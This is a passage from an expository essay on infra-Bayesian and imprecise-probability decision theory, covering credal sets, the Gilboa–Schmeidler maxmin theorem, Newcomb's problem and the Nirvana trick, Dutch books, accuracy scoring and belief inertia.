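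This hypothesis also survives competition with B. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 multiplies a credal set's weight by the upper probability of the evidence. For the partial hypothesis this factor is 1, because some member of its set predicted the observed bits exactly. B's factor is 0.594 for each pair, so after 50 pairs its weight relative to the partial hypothesis has fallen to about one 200-billionth of its initial value. The odd bits cannot count against the partial hypothesis, but a single even bit equal to 1 would refute it.

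Partial hypotheses can also describe an environment that the agent acts on. In Kosoy's example, a computer sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. Their total number of trips is predictable on average, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. If a light is red for r seconds of a 60-second cycle, a driver's average wait is r/60 × r/2 seconds. Suppose the computer can make both lights red for 30 seconds, or the beach light red for 20 and the cinema light red for 40.

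| Setting | Wait on the beach road | Wait on the cinema road | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 and 40 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

If four fifths of the drivers go to the beach, the second setting is better, with an average wait of 5.3 seconds. Maximin chooses the first, whose average wait doesn't depend on the split.

### A longer list or a prior over the set

A Bayesian can reply that the agent with hypotheses A and B had too few hypotheses. If it had also considered "even bits are 0 and odd bits are almost always 1", it would soon have believed that. A rich enough class can even exploit a partial regularity when the rest of the sequence follows no rule, as Solomonoff's normalised predictor did in the earlier example of repeated bits. But a computer can only approximate that predictor. An agent that must finish its calculations has to leave some hypotheses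 out, and the example with A and B shows that the omissions can matter even for a regularity the agent had thought of.

A Bayesian could instead use a hierarchical prior, which keeps every member of the credal set and assigns probabilities to them. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set in this way. Kosoy first raised a technical problem, which is that it is unclear what such an average would be in an infinite-dimensional space.

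Even when it is clear which average to use, the resulting prior turns ignorance about single bits into confidence about long sequences of them. The most even-handed average treats the odd-numbered bits as tosses of a fair coin. An agent that adopts it is more than 99.9% sure that between 4,800 and 5,200 of the first 10,000 odd-numbered bits will be 1s, although it started with no opinion about them. If it instead spread its credence over coins of every bias, it would be certain that the proportion of 1s will converge.

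In return, the hierarchical prior lets the agent learn from the odd bits. If most of them turn out to be 1s, an agent whose prior covers every possible bias will come to expect more 1s, whereas the partial hypothesis places no constraint on them. An infra-Bayesian agent needs further hypotheses to learn this, so it also benefits from a longer list, but an incomplete list harms it less than it harms a Bayesian agent.

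### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

The argument from realizability supports having a set of distributions, but not choosing by the worst case. A theorem from economics derives both from assumptions about preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, consider a person who ranks acts. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, the axioms are:

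1. Weak order: she can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h, for every constant act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Continuity: if she prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. Monotonicity: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
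5. Uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of them is at least as good as f.
6. Non-degeneracy: she is not indifferent between all acts.

The standard theory has a stronger second axiom, which allows h to be any act. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion, and a person is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. An equal mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 whatever ball she draws, so it is as good as a bet on a fair coin. Many people prefer the coin to either bet on the urn, as in Ellsberg's examples. The stronger axiom rules out this preference. Since she is indifferent between the two bets on the urn, she would have to remain indifferent after mixing each bet equally with the bet on black, which turns the bet on red into the coin bet and leaves the bet on black unchanged.

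Certainty-independence doesn't have this consequence, because neither bet is a constant act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores hedging. A bet on black offsets the risk of a bet on red, whereas a constant act can't offset any risk.

They prove that a person satisfies the first five axioms exactly when she ranks acts by

min over P in C of E_P(u(f)),

where u is a utility function and C is a credal set. Adding the sixth axiom makes C unique. The proof runs as follows:

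1. On constant acts, certainty-independence amounts to the usual independence axiom, which yields the utility function u.
2. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let I(f) be the utility of that constant act, with f now standing for the utilities that the original act gives in each state.
3. Certainty-independence implies that I(af + c) = aI(f) + c for any constant c and any a ≥ 0.
4. Uncertainty aversion then implies that I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g).
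5. For each f, a theorem about separating convex sets supplies a distribution P with E_P(f) = I(f) and E_P(g) ≥ I(g) for every g. The set C is the closed convex hull of these distributions.

If mixing never made her better off, the inequality in step 4 would be an equality, and C would contain only one distribution. So in this setting, a person gives up additivity exactly to the extent that she values hedges.

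The theorem doesn't show that she should value hedges. If we reverse the fifth axiom, so that she dislikes them, then by the same reasoning she maximises her best-case expectation. The theorem also doesn't show that C describes what she knows, because it derives C from her choices. A cautious person with a lot of information could have the same C as a bolder person with less. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer another interpretation, in which C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then support the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for experimenters without a known prior.

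The theorem also covers only part of the infra-Bayesian theory, because Step 3 gives the property that defines crisp infradistributions. An agent whose a-measures have unequal masses or guaranteed payoffs therefore violates certainty-independence.

### An opponent who moves second

Planning for the worst case is easier to justify if someone is trying to bring it about. Suppose an agent names heads or tails, an opponent places a coin with one side up, and the agent gets 1 if the coin matches its choice and 0 otherwise. The agent thinks the opponent will show heads with probability 0.6, so it names heads and expects 0.6. If the opponent has read the agent's program, he can predict this choice and show tails, and the agent gets 0.

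The agent can protect itself by choosing at random. If it names each side with probability 1/2, and the opponent knows this but can't foresee the result, its expected payoff is 1/2 whatever he does. Under a single distribution over the opponent's moves, though, the expected payoff of a random choice is an average of those of heads and tails. This average can't exceed the better of the two, so an agent with additive credences never expects to gain by randomising. Under the credal set of all distributions, heads and tails are each worth 0 and the random choice is worth 1/2. Kosoy notes that random decisions can be strictly better than every deterministic one in this theory, as in zero-sum games.

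A Bayesian can get the same result by letting her credences about the opponent depend on her policy. Whichever side she plans to name, she is certain that he will show the other. Each policy then has an ordinary probability distribution, and randomising is still worth 1/2. Additivity fails only if she must use the same belief about the opponent's move for every policy. A credal set is a convenient way to represent that belief, because she can list what the opponent could do without working out his reply to each policy in advance.

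Both approaches give the right answer because the opponent is hostile. If he wanted the agent to succeed, he would show heads whenever it planned to name heads, and the agent could get 1 instead of 1/2. The traffic example is closer to the case of a friendly opponent, because drivers who know the lights are more likely to avoid the slow road than to crowd onto it. Kosoy explains that the opponent in a game is a real player, but when an agent is merely uncertain, the "opponent" is a mathematical representation of its aversion to uncertainty that it can't quantify.

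### Belot's charge of immodesty

The philosopher Gordon Belot has a different objection to additive credences, based on what they imply about the agent's own future success. Weatherson (2015) sets out the argument in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*. An agent will see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and wonders whether it is periodic, meaning it repeats the same finite block forever. The agent succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually reaches the correct side of 1/2 and stays there.

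Two requirements seem reasonable:

- Open-mindedness: whatever the agent has seen so far, some further data would push its credence above 1/2, and some other data would push it below.
- Modesty: before it sees any data, its credence that it will succeed is less than 1.

Open-mindedness guarantees that some sequences defeat the agent. One can build such a sequence by adding data that push the agent's credence above 1/2, then data that push it below, and so on forever. In a precise topological sense, the agent fails on nearly all sequences. But Belot proves that an agent with a single, countably additive distribution cannot meet both requirements. If it is open-minded, it gives the sequences that would defeat it a total probability of 0, so it must be certain that it will succeed.

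Weatherson replies with a set of distributions that is both open-minded and modest. He starts with a distribution Q that gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a list of periodic sequences, with shorter blocks more probable. He describes a family F of sequences that defeat Q by changing direction each time Q's probabilities have nearly settled. Every member of his set gives half its weight to Q and spreads the other half over sequences in F, each in a different way.

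Suppose the actual sequence is in F. A member that gave this sequence some weight will eventually give it a high probability. But if a member gave all its extra weight to other sequences in F, it will behave like Q once those are refuted, and never settle. The agent therefore fails, because Weatherson counts it as successful only if all the members eventually stay on the correct side of 1/2. Each member gives F a probability of 1/2, so each gives the agent at least a 1/2 probability of failing, yet each gives its own success a probability of 1. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which can have a reasonable view of its own powers even if no single legislator does.

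Weatherson concedes that no rational person would hold this belief. It concerns only one question, and a few observations can remove its modesty. If the data begin 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a block has appeared twice and started a third time, so every member reduces to Q and the agent becomes certain of success. He calls the construction a consistency proof because it shows that an agent with imprecise credences can meet both requirements, which an agent with precise credences can't do. He updates every member by Bayes' rule, the method Kosoy and Appel rejected, and he doesn't use maximin.

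Belot's result needs countable additivity, so someone can avoid it by rejecting only that axiom, as de Finetti did, and keep a single distribution and finite additivity. Belot's argument is therefore a reason to relax some axiom, but only a weak reason to relax finite additivity.

### Newcomb's problem

In some environments, what happens depends on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* makes him 99% accurate. With a perfect predictor and simpler payoffs, the problem looks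 like this:

| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Taking both boxes yields 1 more in each column. But an agent that takes one box will get 10, and an agent that takes both will get 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can go wrong here, as Aryal and colleagues explain using a result from Bell and others. An agent that learns the values of its actions can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that is still best in the environment that the policy itself creates. Suppose the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box but not what it will do on a given day. However often the agent takes one box, taking both gives 1 more reward than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both.

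Maximin doesn't help by itself. If Murphy may choose either prediction, one box is worth min(10, 0) = 0 and both boxes are worth min(11, 1) = 1, so the agent takes both. The credal set leaves out the fact that the prediction is always correct. Diffractor and Vanessa add this fact with a device they call the Nirvana trick. The model promises the agent a very high reward, Nirvana, whenever its action proves the prediction false. With a reward of 100, the table becomes:

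| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Murphy now avoids false predictions, because they would make the agent better off. Each policy therefore gets the payoff it would get from a perfect predictor, and the agent takes one box. It never collects the promised reward. Any reward above 1 leads to the same choice, and any reward of at least 10 gives both policies their correct values.

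The device can fail if the agent randomises, for example by tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. Either prediction is then false half the time, so the worst case is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, and tossing the coin looks better than taking one box. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore consider only deterministic policies. An agent can still use a coin, but the coin is part of the environment, and the predictor foresees the decision to toss it.

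A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the trick is just evidential decision theory in disguise, with a credence of 0 in false predictions. The two agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, one of the cases in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, he asks the agent for $100. After tails, he pays the agent $10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential decision theorist refuses because paying would only lose $100, but the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts what its policy earns after tails.

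The method can fail if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if he predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is full, which earns 10. But Murphy can leave the box empty by falsely predicting that the agent would take both. The agent then never sees the box full, so it can't prove the prediction false. It takes both boxes and gets 1, the same as an agent that would always take both. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows that a little noise fixes this over many rounds. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent will eventually see it full and prove the prediction false, so Murphy does better to predict correctly.

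### Do probabilities below one explain the result?

In November 2025, the blog post *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* suggested a deeper reason for this success. It starts from the mistaken claim, discussed earlier, that infra-Bayesianism lets the whole space have a probability below 1. The post conjectures that infra-Bayesian agents therefore break the Markov-category rule about discarded outputs, and that this might help them with puzzles like Newcomb's, where information and causation seem to behave oddly. It acknowledges that it can't take the argument further, and notes that Dempster–Shafer theory has the same feature.

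We can test the conjecture by varying one part of the model at a time. In the table below, a false prediction can lead to the real payoff, a promised reward, or missing probability.

| Result of a false prediction | Rule | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real payoff | worst case | 0 | 1 | both |
| reward of 100 | worst case | 10 | 1 | one |
| reward of 100 | average, with credence 0.9 in "he predicted one box" | 19 | 90.1 | both |
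| missing mass that pays 0 | worst case | 0 | 0 | either |
| missing mass that pays 11, the best payoff | worst case | 10 | 1 | one |

The second row is the Nirvana trick. Its belief state consists of ordinary distributions over the two predictions, each summing to 1. It is crisp, so it also obeys the rule about discarded outputs. The agent takes one box even though no probability is missing, so the conjecture's explanation can't be right for this model.

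The fifth row is the construction from *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses measures that total less than 1. The missing mass counts as the best payoff, so Murphy avoids it, as in XOR blackmail. The fourth row has the same missing mass but counts it as a payoff of 0, so the agent has no reason to take one box. The third row keeps the promised reward but replaces the worst case with an average, so the agent takes both boxes in the hope of proving the prediction false.

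The agent takes one box because it both chooses by the worst case and treats a false prediction as good for it. Its belief state is non-additive, since each prediction has a lower probability of 0 and the two together have 1. But non-additivity alone doesn't explain the choice, because the belief state is also non-additive in the first row, where the agent takes both boxes.

### The charge of pessimism

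An agent that judges actions by their worst case seems likely to be too timid. If it can't rule out that a meteor will kill it tomorrow, every action has the same worst case, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that the worst case is only a guaranteed minimum, and that an agent without a real adversary will do better. That is true of the payoffs, but it doesn't help the agent choose between actions when their guaranteed minimums are all equally bad.

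Appel has a better answer, which came up earlier with updating. Hypotheses under which no action matters don't affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines, with expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4. It gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything at all could happen. Under the second hypothesis, both machines are worth 0. The first machine is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 overall and the second 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the agent still plays the first. This is the ε-contaminated belief that Dev held, with ε = 0.05.

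The answer is less complete if some actions keep their value in a disaster. Suppose the agent can also spend the day saying goodbye to its friends, which is worth 0.2 on a normal day and 0.1 if a meteor is coming. With the same probabilities, saying goodbye is worth 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195, so the agent still plays the first machine. But if it doesn't assign the meteor a probability and judges each action by its worse case, the machine is worth 0 and saying goodbye is worth 0.1, so it spends every day saying goodbye.

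Appel accepts this, and distinguishes full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor from an ordinary probability that one should worry about it. The agent escapes paralysis only if it has the ordinary probability, so someone has to decide which fears get one. A Bayesian will ask why an agent that can put a number on the meteor can't put one on everything else. The reply from realizability is that the agent can give a vague hypothesis a weight of 0.05 without describing in detail what would happen if the hypothesis were true.

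## Is it irrational to have credences that do not add to one?

A Bayesian who wants to assign a probability to every proposition can appeal to two classical arguments for Kolmogorov's axioms, one about bets and the other about accuracy.

### Selling both sides

Suppose Iris has a credence of 0.4 in a claim A and 0.4 in its denial, and treats each credence as a fair price. She will buy or sell for 0.4 a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and also one that pays 1 if A is false. A bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 0.8. One of them must win, so she pays out 1 and loses 0.2 whatever happens. If her credences had been 0.6 and 0.6, he would have sold her both tickets for 1.2, and she would have got back 1.

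Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used the idea to defend the axioms. Carla, who breaks normalisation, sells a ticket on the whole space for 0.9 and has to pay 1. Dev, who breaks additivity, sells tickets on dry, rain and snow for a total of 0.9 and also has to pay 1. If a person's fair prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can lose in every outcome, because each bet, and therefore the whole set, has an expectation of 0 under her own distribution.

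The argument assumes that people buy and sell at the same price. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, point out that real bookmakers sell bets for more than they think the bets are worth, while gamblers look for bargains. The assumption matters because selling a ticket is the same as buying the opposite one. If Iris sells a ticket on A for 0.4, she loses 0.6 if A is true and gains 0.4 if it is false. Buying a ticket on not-A for 0.6 has the same result. So her offer to sell A at 0.4 is also an offer to buy not-A at 0.6. Her stated price for not-A is only 0.4, and the bookmaker profits from the difference.

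In Walley's theory, the 0.4 is only the most that Iris would pay for a ticket. The least she would accept for a ticket on A is 1 minus the most she would pay for a ticket on not-A, or 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. These two prices are the lower and upper probabilities of A, and she doesn't trade at prices between them. If she sells both tickets at 0.6 each, she receives 1.2 and pays out 1. If she buys both at 0.4 each, she pays 0.8 and gets back 1, so she gains 0.2 either way.

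One can object that a buying price is not a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Williamson's complaint that a person may refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, which tells us little about what she believes. It contrasts this with Mark Kaplan's view that someone who names 0.8 because she has to name some number may have no reason to choose that one. De Finetti defined a credence as a betting rate, but Titelbaum writes in *Precise Credences* that philosophers now tend to treat betting as only one aspect of having a credence. On that view, the Dutch book argument also needs the premise that a rational person with a credence of 0.4 in A would sell a ticket on A for 0.4, which defenders of lower probabilities deny.

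### Sure loss and coherence

Walley's theory still places limits on buying prices. A person avoids sure loss if no finite collection of purchases at her prices loses her money in every outcome. She is coherent if, in addition, the purchases she accepts never imply that she should pay more for something than her stated price. Equivalently, she avoids sure loss if at least one probability distribution gives every payoff an expectation no lower than her price for it, and she is coherent if each price is the lowest expectation of the payoff over all such distributions.

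Suppose someone will pay at most 0.8 for a guaranteed payoff of 1. She can't lose, because she gains at least 0.2 whenever she buys. But she would refuse to buy at 0.9, and so would turn down a sure gain of 0.1. Her maximum price avoids sure loss but is not coherent, because a coherent maximum price is never below the worst possible payoff.

Three of the earlier belief states show all the possibilities.

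| | Prices for dry, rain, snow | Price for each pair | Price for all three | Avoids sure loss | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | no | no |
| Carla | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Dev | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |

Eve can buy the tickets on the three pairs for 2.1. Exactly two of them win whatever the weather, so she gets back 2. Her credences are superadditive, but she faces a sure loss because no probability distribution gives every event at least the credence she gives it. Dev has done nothing wrong by this standard. Carla makes the mistake from the last example, which is to underprice a certainty. She has a defence if her missing 0.1 is the probability that nobody will pay, because a ticket on the whole space is then not certain to pay 1.

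An infradistribution's values are also buying prices if it is C-additive, meaning that a sure bonus raises every value by the amount of the bonus. If it isn't C-additive, they may not be. For example, the odd belief about a fair coin from earlier, h(f) = min(2μ(f), 1), values a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails at 1 each. Someone who paid those prices would spend 2 and get back 1. But an agent that starts with nothing and decides by h will pay p for a ticket f only if h(f − p) is at least h(0) = 0. That requires μ(f) ≥ p, so the agent pays at most 0.5 for either ticket, and the bookmaker can't exploit it.

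### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce and others object that losing money is a practical failure, which can't show that a belief is defective as a belief. In 1998 Joyce adapted a second argument of de Finetti's, which penalises credences for their distance from the truth. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the Brier score adds up the squared differences. If A is true, Iris's credences of 0.4 and 0.4 cost

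(1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Iris's credences have the same total squared error if A is false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so Iris could have been closer to the truth whether A was true or false.

We can picture Iris's two credences as a point on a plane. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and credences that add to one lie on the line through them. Moving any other point straight towards this line brings it closer to both truths. If the credences fall short of 1 by s, adding s/2 to each lowers the penalty by s²/2, which is 0.02 for Iris. If a point is already on the line between the truths, moving it closer to one takes it further from the other.

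The result depends on how one measures distance. If we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, both pairs of credences cost exactly 1. The usual defence of the Brier score is that it is strictly proper, meaning that a person with a probability distribution minimises her expected penalty only by reporting that distribution. If her probability for a claim is p and she reports x, her expected penalty for that claim is

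p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest only when x = p. Plain differences encourage exaggeration. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3. The Brier score is not the only suitable rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace it in de Finetti's argument.

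If Iris's two numbers are her best estimates of the truth values, she has no good reply. But if they are lower probabilities, her belief state is a credal set in which the probability of A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and every member lies on the line. The point (0.4, 0.4) takes its first number from one member and its second from another. Scoring that point as an estimate is like criticising a builder for failing to predict the price of a job when the builder said only that it would cost at least 40,000.

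### Scoring a whole set

The natural next step is to score the credal set itself. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise this slightly and show that the following assumptions contradict each other:

1. A belief about a claim can be any set of probabilities, including any interval.
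2. Its inaccuracy is a single number that depends only on the belief and on whether the claim is true.
3. Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
4. If accuracy makes a belief rational from a person's point of view, it does the same for any other belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
5. A rational person regards her own belief as the only rational one, a condition called strict immodesty.

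The trouble arises because an interval's two ends can vary separately, so the intervals fill a two-dimensional region. Each interval gets one score if the claim is true and one if it is false. By assumptions 4 and 5, no interval can do at least as well as another in both cases, so the pairs of scores must lie on a curve along which one score falls as the other rises. A continuous rule that maps a two-dimensional region onto a curve must give some different intervals the same pair of scores, which the assumptions forbid. A precise credence is a single number, so precise credences fit on the curve.

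Giving up continuity doesn't help much, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help at all. Joyce gives up the second assumption. If a credence is an interval, one could take its inaccuracy to be the range of its members' inaccuracies. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this reasoning would also count against giving precise credences a single score. Someone with precise credences may be right about the climate of Seattle and wrong about the location of Munich, and it is equally unclear how to combine the two into one number. Yet the argument against Iris needs such a total, because it adds her penalties for A and not-A.

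Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop strict immodesty. A rational person must then find her own credence rational, but she may find other credences rational too. Experimenters originally used strictly proper scoring rules to get honest reports, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no reason why a believer should find every credence but her own irrational. But their solution, together with some plausible conditions on scoring, implies that every interval gets exactly the same scores as some single probability between its ends. If that probability is the midpoint, complete ignorance about A is always as accurate as a credence of 0.5.

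Accuracy then never gives a reason to prefer an interval. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that anyone who bases rationality on accuracy must reject the claim that some evidence requires imprecise credences, and will have trouble defending even the claim that it permits them. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that some accuracy measures support imprecision, but only when combined with certain decision rules. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, note that the standard approaches let a person switch between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence. On their alternative, she may arbitrarily make an imprecise credence precise, but not the reverse.

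One can conclude from these results either that imprecise credences are irrational or that rational belief involves more than accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler choose the latter and give an example that doesn't involve imprecision. A historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Someone else believes it too, but only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian's is better supported. Similarly, a person who has tossed a coin many times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, even if a credence of 0.5 would be equally accurate for both. So the accuracy results do not refute credal sets, but defending them requires a view about evidence that accuracy scores can't confirm.

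In *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, Konek (2023) tries to measure the accuracy of imprecise beliefs by the bets a person with those beliefs would accept or reject. Iris's interval for A runs from 0.4 to 0.6. She accepts a bet that wins 2 if A is true and loses 1 otherwise, because its lowest expected value is 0.2. If A is false, she has accepted a losing bet, which Konek calls a type 1 error. She rejects a bet that wins 1 if A is true and loses 1 otherwise, because its lowest expected value is −0.2. If A is true, she has rejected a winning bet, which is a type 2 error. Widening the interval leads to fewer type 1 errors and more type 2 errors.

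Konek's scores add up the errors over all possible bets. If accepting a loss counts exactly as much as missing a gain of the same size, the score is strictly proper for ordinary distributions. In another of his examples, losses count for more, and every incoherent belief has a rival that does better in every outcome. He wants to find, for each coherent credal set, a scoring rule under which that set has no such rival but every incoherent belief does. The impossibility theorem doesn't exclude this, because the rule can differ from one credal set to another. Konek reports progress but has not achieved this aim.

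Forecasters already score intervals. Konek explains that during the COVID-19 pandemic, modelling teams from around the world submitted intervals for numbers such as cases and deaths to a US-funded forecasting hub. The penalty was the width of the interval plus, if the true number fell outside it, 2/α times the distance by which it missed. With α = 0.2, an interval from 80 to 120 receives a penalty of 40 if the truth is 100 and 140 if the truth is 130. The scheme rewarded teams for reporting the central range of a predictive distribution, so it elicited two facts about a precise belief, not a credal set.

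*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Fröhlich and Williamson, which its own results parallel, that proper scoring and calibration can disagree for imprecise forecasts, though they agree for precise ones. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.7. If she says "between 0 and 1" every day, her forecasts will never conflict with the observed frequencies, but they will be useless.

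### Elga's two bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that credences should be sharp, meaning single numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, a person knows nothing about a coin's bias but knows that someone is about to offer her two bets on it, one after the other.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −10 | 15 |
| Second bet | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

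The expectation of each bet ranges from −10 to 15 over her credal set, and refusing is worth 0. If she may refuse a bet because its expectation is positive on some probabilities in the set and negative on others, she may refuse both and miss a certain gain of 5. A person with a single probability p for heads can't permissibly refuse both, because her expectations of 15 − 25p from the first bet and 25p − 10 from the second always add up to 5, so at least one is positive. Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both.

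Jake Chandler, as well as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that a certain kind of rule forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Maximin also forbids it if the person looks ahead. Once she holds the first bet, adding the second raises her worst case from −10 to 5, so she will take it. Knowing this, she values the first bet at 5 and takes that too. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she refuses each bet in turn, but she never knowingly passes up a sure gain.

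Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele instead defend rules under which refusing both bets is permissible, and argue that the rule preferred by Elga's other critics has counterintuitive consequences in other cases. According to the encyclopedia, an argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. A person who can't rank two careers could likewise make a series of permissible choices and end up worse off than she had to be. In any case, a bad decision rule would be a reason to change the rule, but not necessarily the belief.

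### A prior that never learns

Complete ignorance causes a more serious problem. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and a person's credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for the claim that it is the 0.9 coin. She sees ten heads and conditions every member of the set on this result. The odds in favour of the 0.9 coin rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But a member that started with odds of 3.5 billion to 1 against is now only at 1/2, members that started lower are still below 1/2, and the member that started at 0 stays there. Her set still runs from 0 to 1, and no number of tosses will change this. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and it goes back at least to Isaac Levi's work of 1980.

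Walley was unconcerned because he thought that a trivial prior should lead to a trivial posterior, and that priors close to complete ignorance can give reasonable results. The table shows the lower probability of the 0.9 coin after a run of heads, for complete ignorance and two narrower intervals.

| Heads in a row | From 0 to 1 | From 0.01 to 0.99 | From 0.001 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
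| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. But this rules out a case that imprecise credences seemed well suited to represent. In *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, Elkin (2017) defends credal sets as a model of complete ignorance but concludes that they have shortcomings in inductive reasoning.

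Another response is to change how beliefs update, for instance by discarding members that gave the evidence a very low probability. Kosoy and Appel's update discards nothing, but it can also escape inertia. Let f₁ and f₂ be what a bet pays if the coin is the 0.9 coin or the 0.1 coin, and suppose the agent would have received the best payoff, 1, on any other evidence (g = 1 in the earlier notation). After n heads in a row, the completely ignorant agent values the bet at

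min(f₁, 1 − (1/9)ⁿ(1 − f₂)).

A ticket on the 0.9 coin is therefore worth 8/9 after one head and 80/81 after two. If the agent would instead have received nothing on other evidence (g = 0), the ticket's value stays at 0 forever. So whether this agent learns depends on what it would have received on other evidence. Like Hana's value for her ticket on heads, the agent's new value for its ticket is a guide to betting and not a measure of confidence.

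### In defence of precise credences

With Walley's remedy, the result depends heavily on where the prior interval starts. After three heads, the lower probability is 0.88 if the interval started at 0.01 and 0.42 if it started at 0.001, and near-ignorance gives no reason to prefer either starting point. Defenders of imprecision had complained that choosing between 0.75 and 0.7497 is arbitrary, but choosing the ends of an interval seems no less arbitrary. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) uses this kind of worry against the whole approach. She traces the arbitrariness to an idealisation in the imprecise view, and argues that without it the view effectively becomes a kind of precise view, on which a person is uncertain about what she ought to believe. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires,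 and that a single distribution is too simple for some purposes.

A single distribution can record how much evidence a person has, because more evidence makes her credence more stable. Suppose she starts with an even spread of credence over every possible bias of a coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2, and seeing one head raises it to 2/3. If she has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, her credence is also 1/2, but another head raises it only to about 0.505. However, this stability gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin to the same bet on an untested one, since both have an expectation of 1/2. Whether that is a shortcoming depends on whether Ellsberg's preferences are rational.

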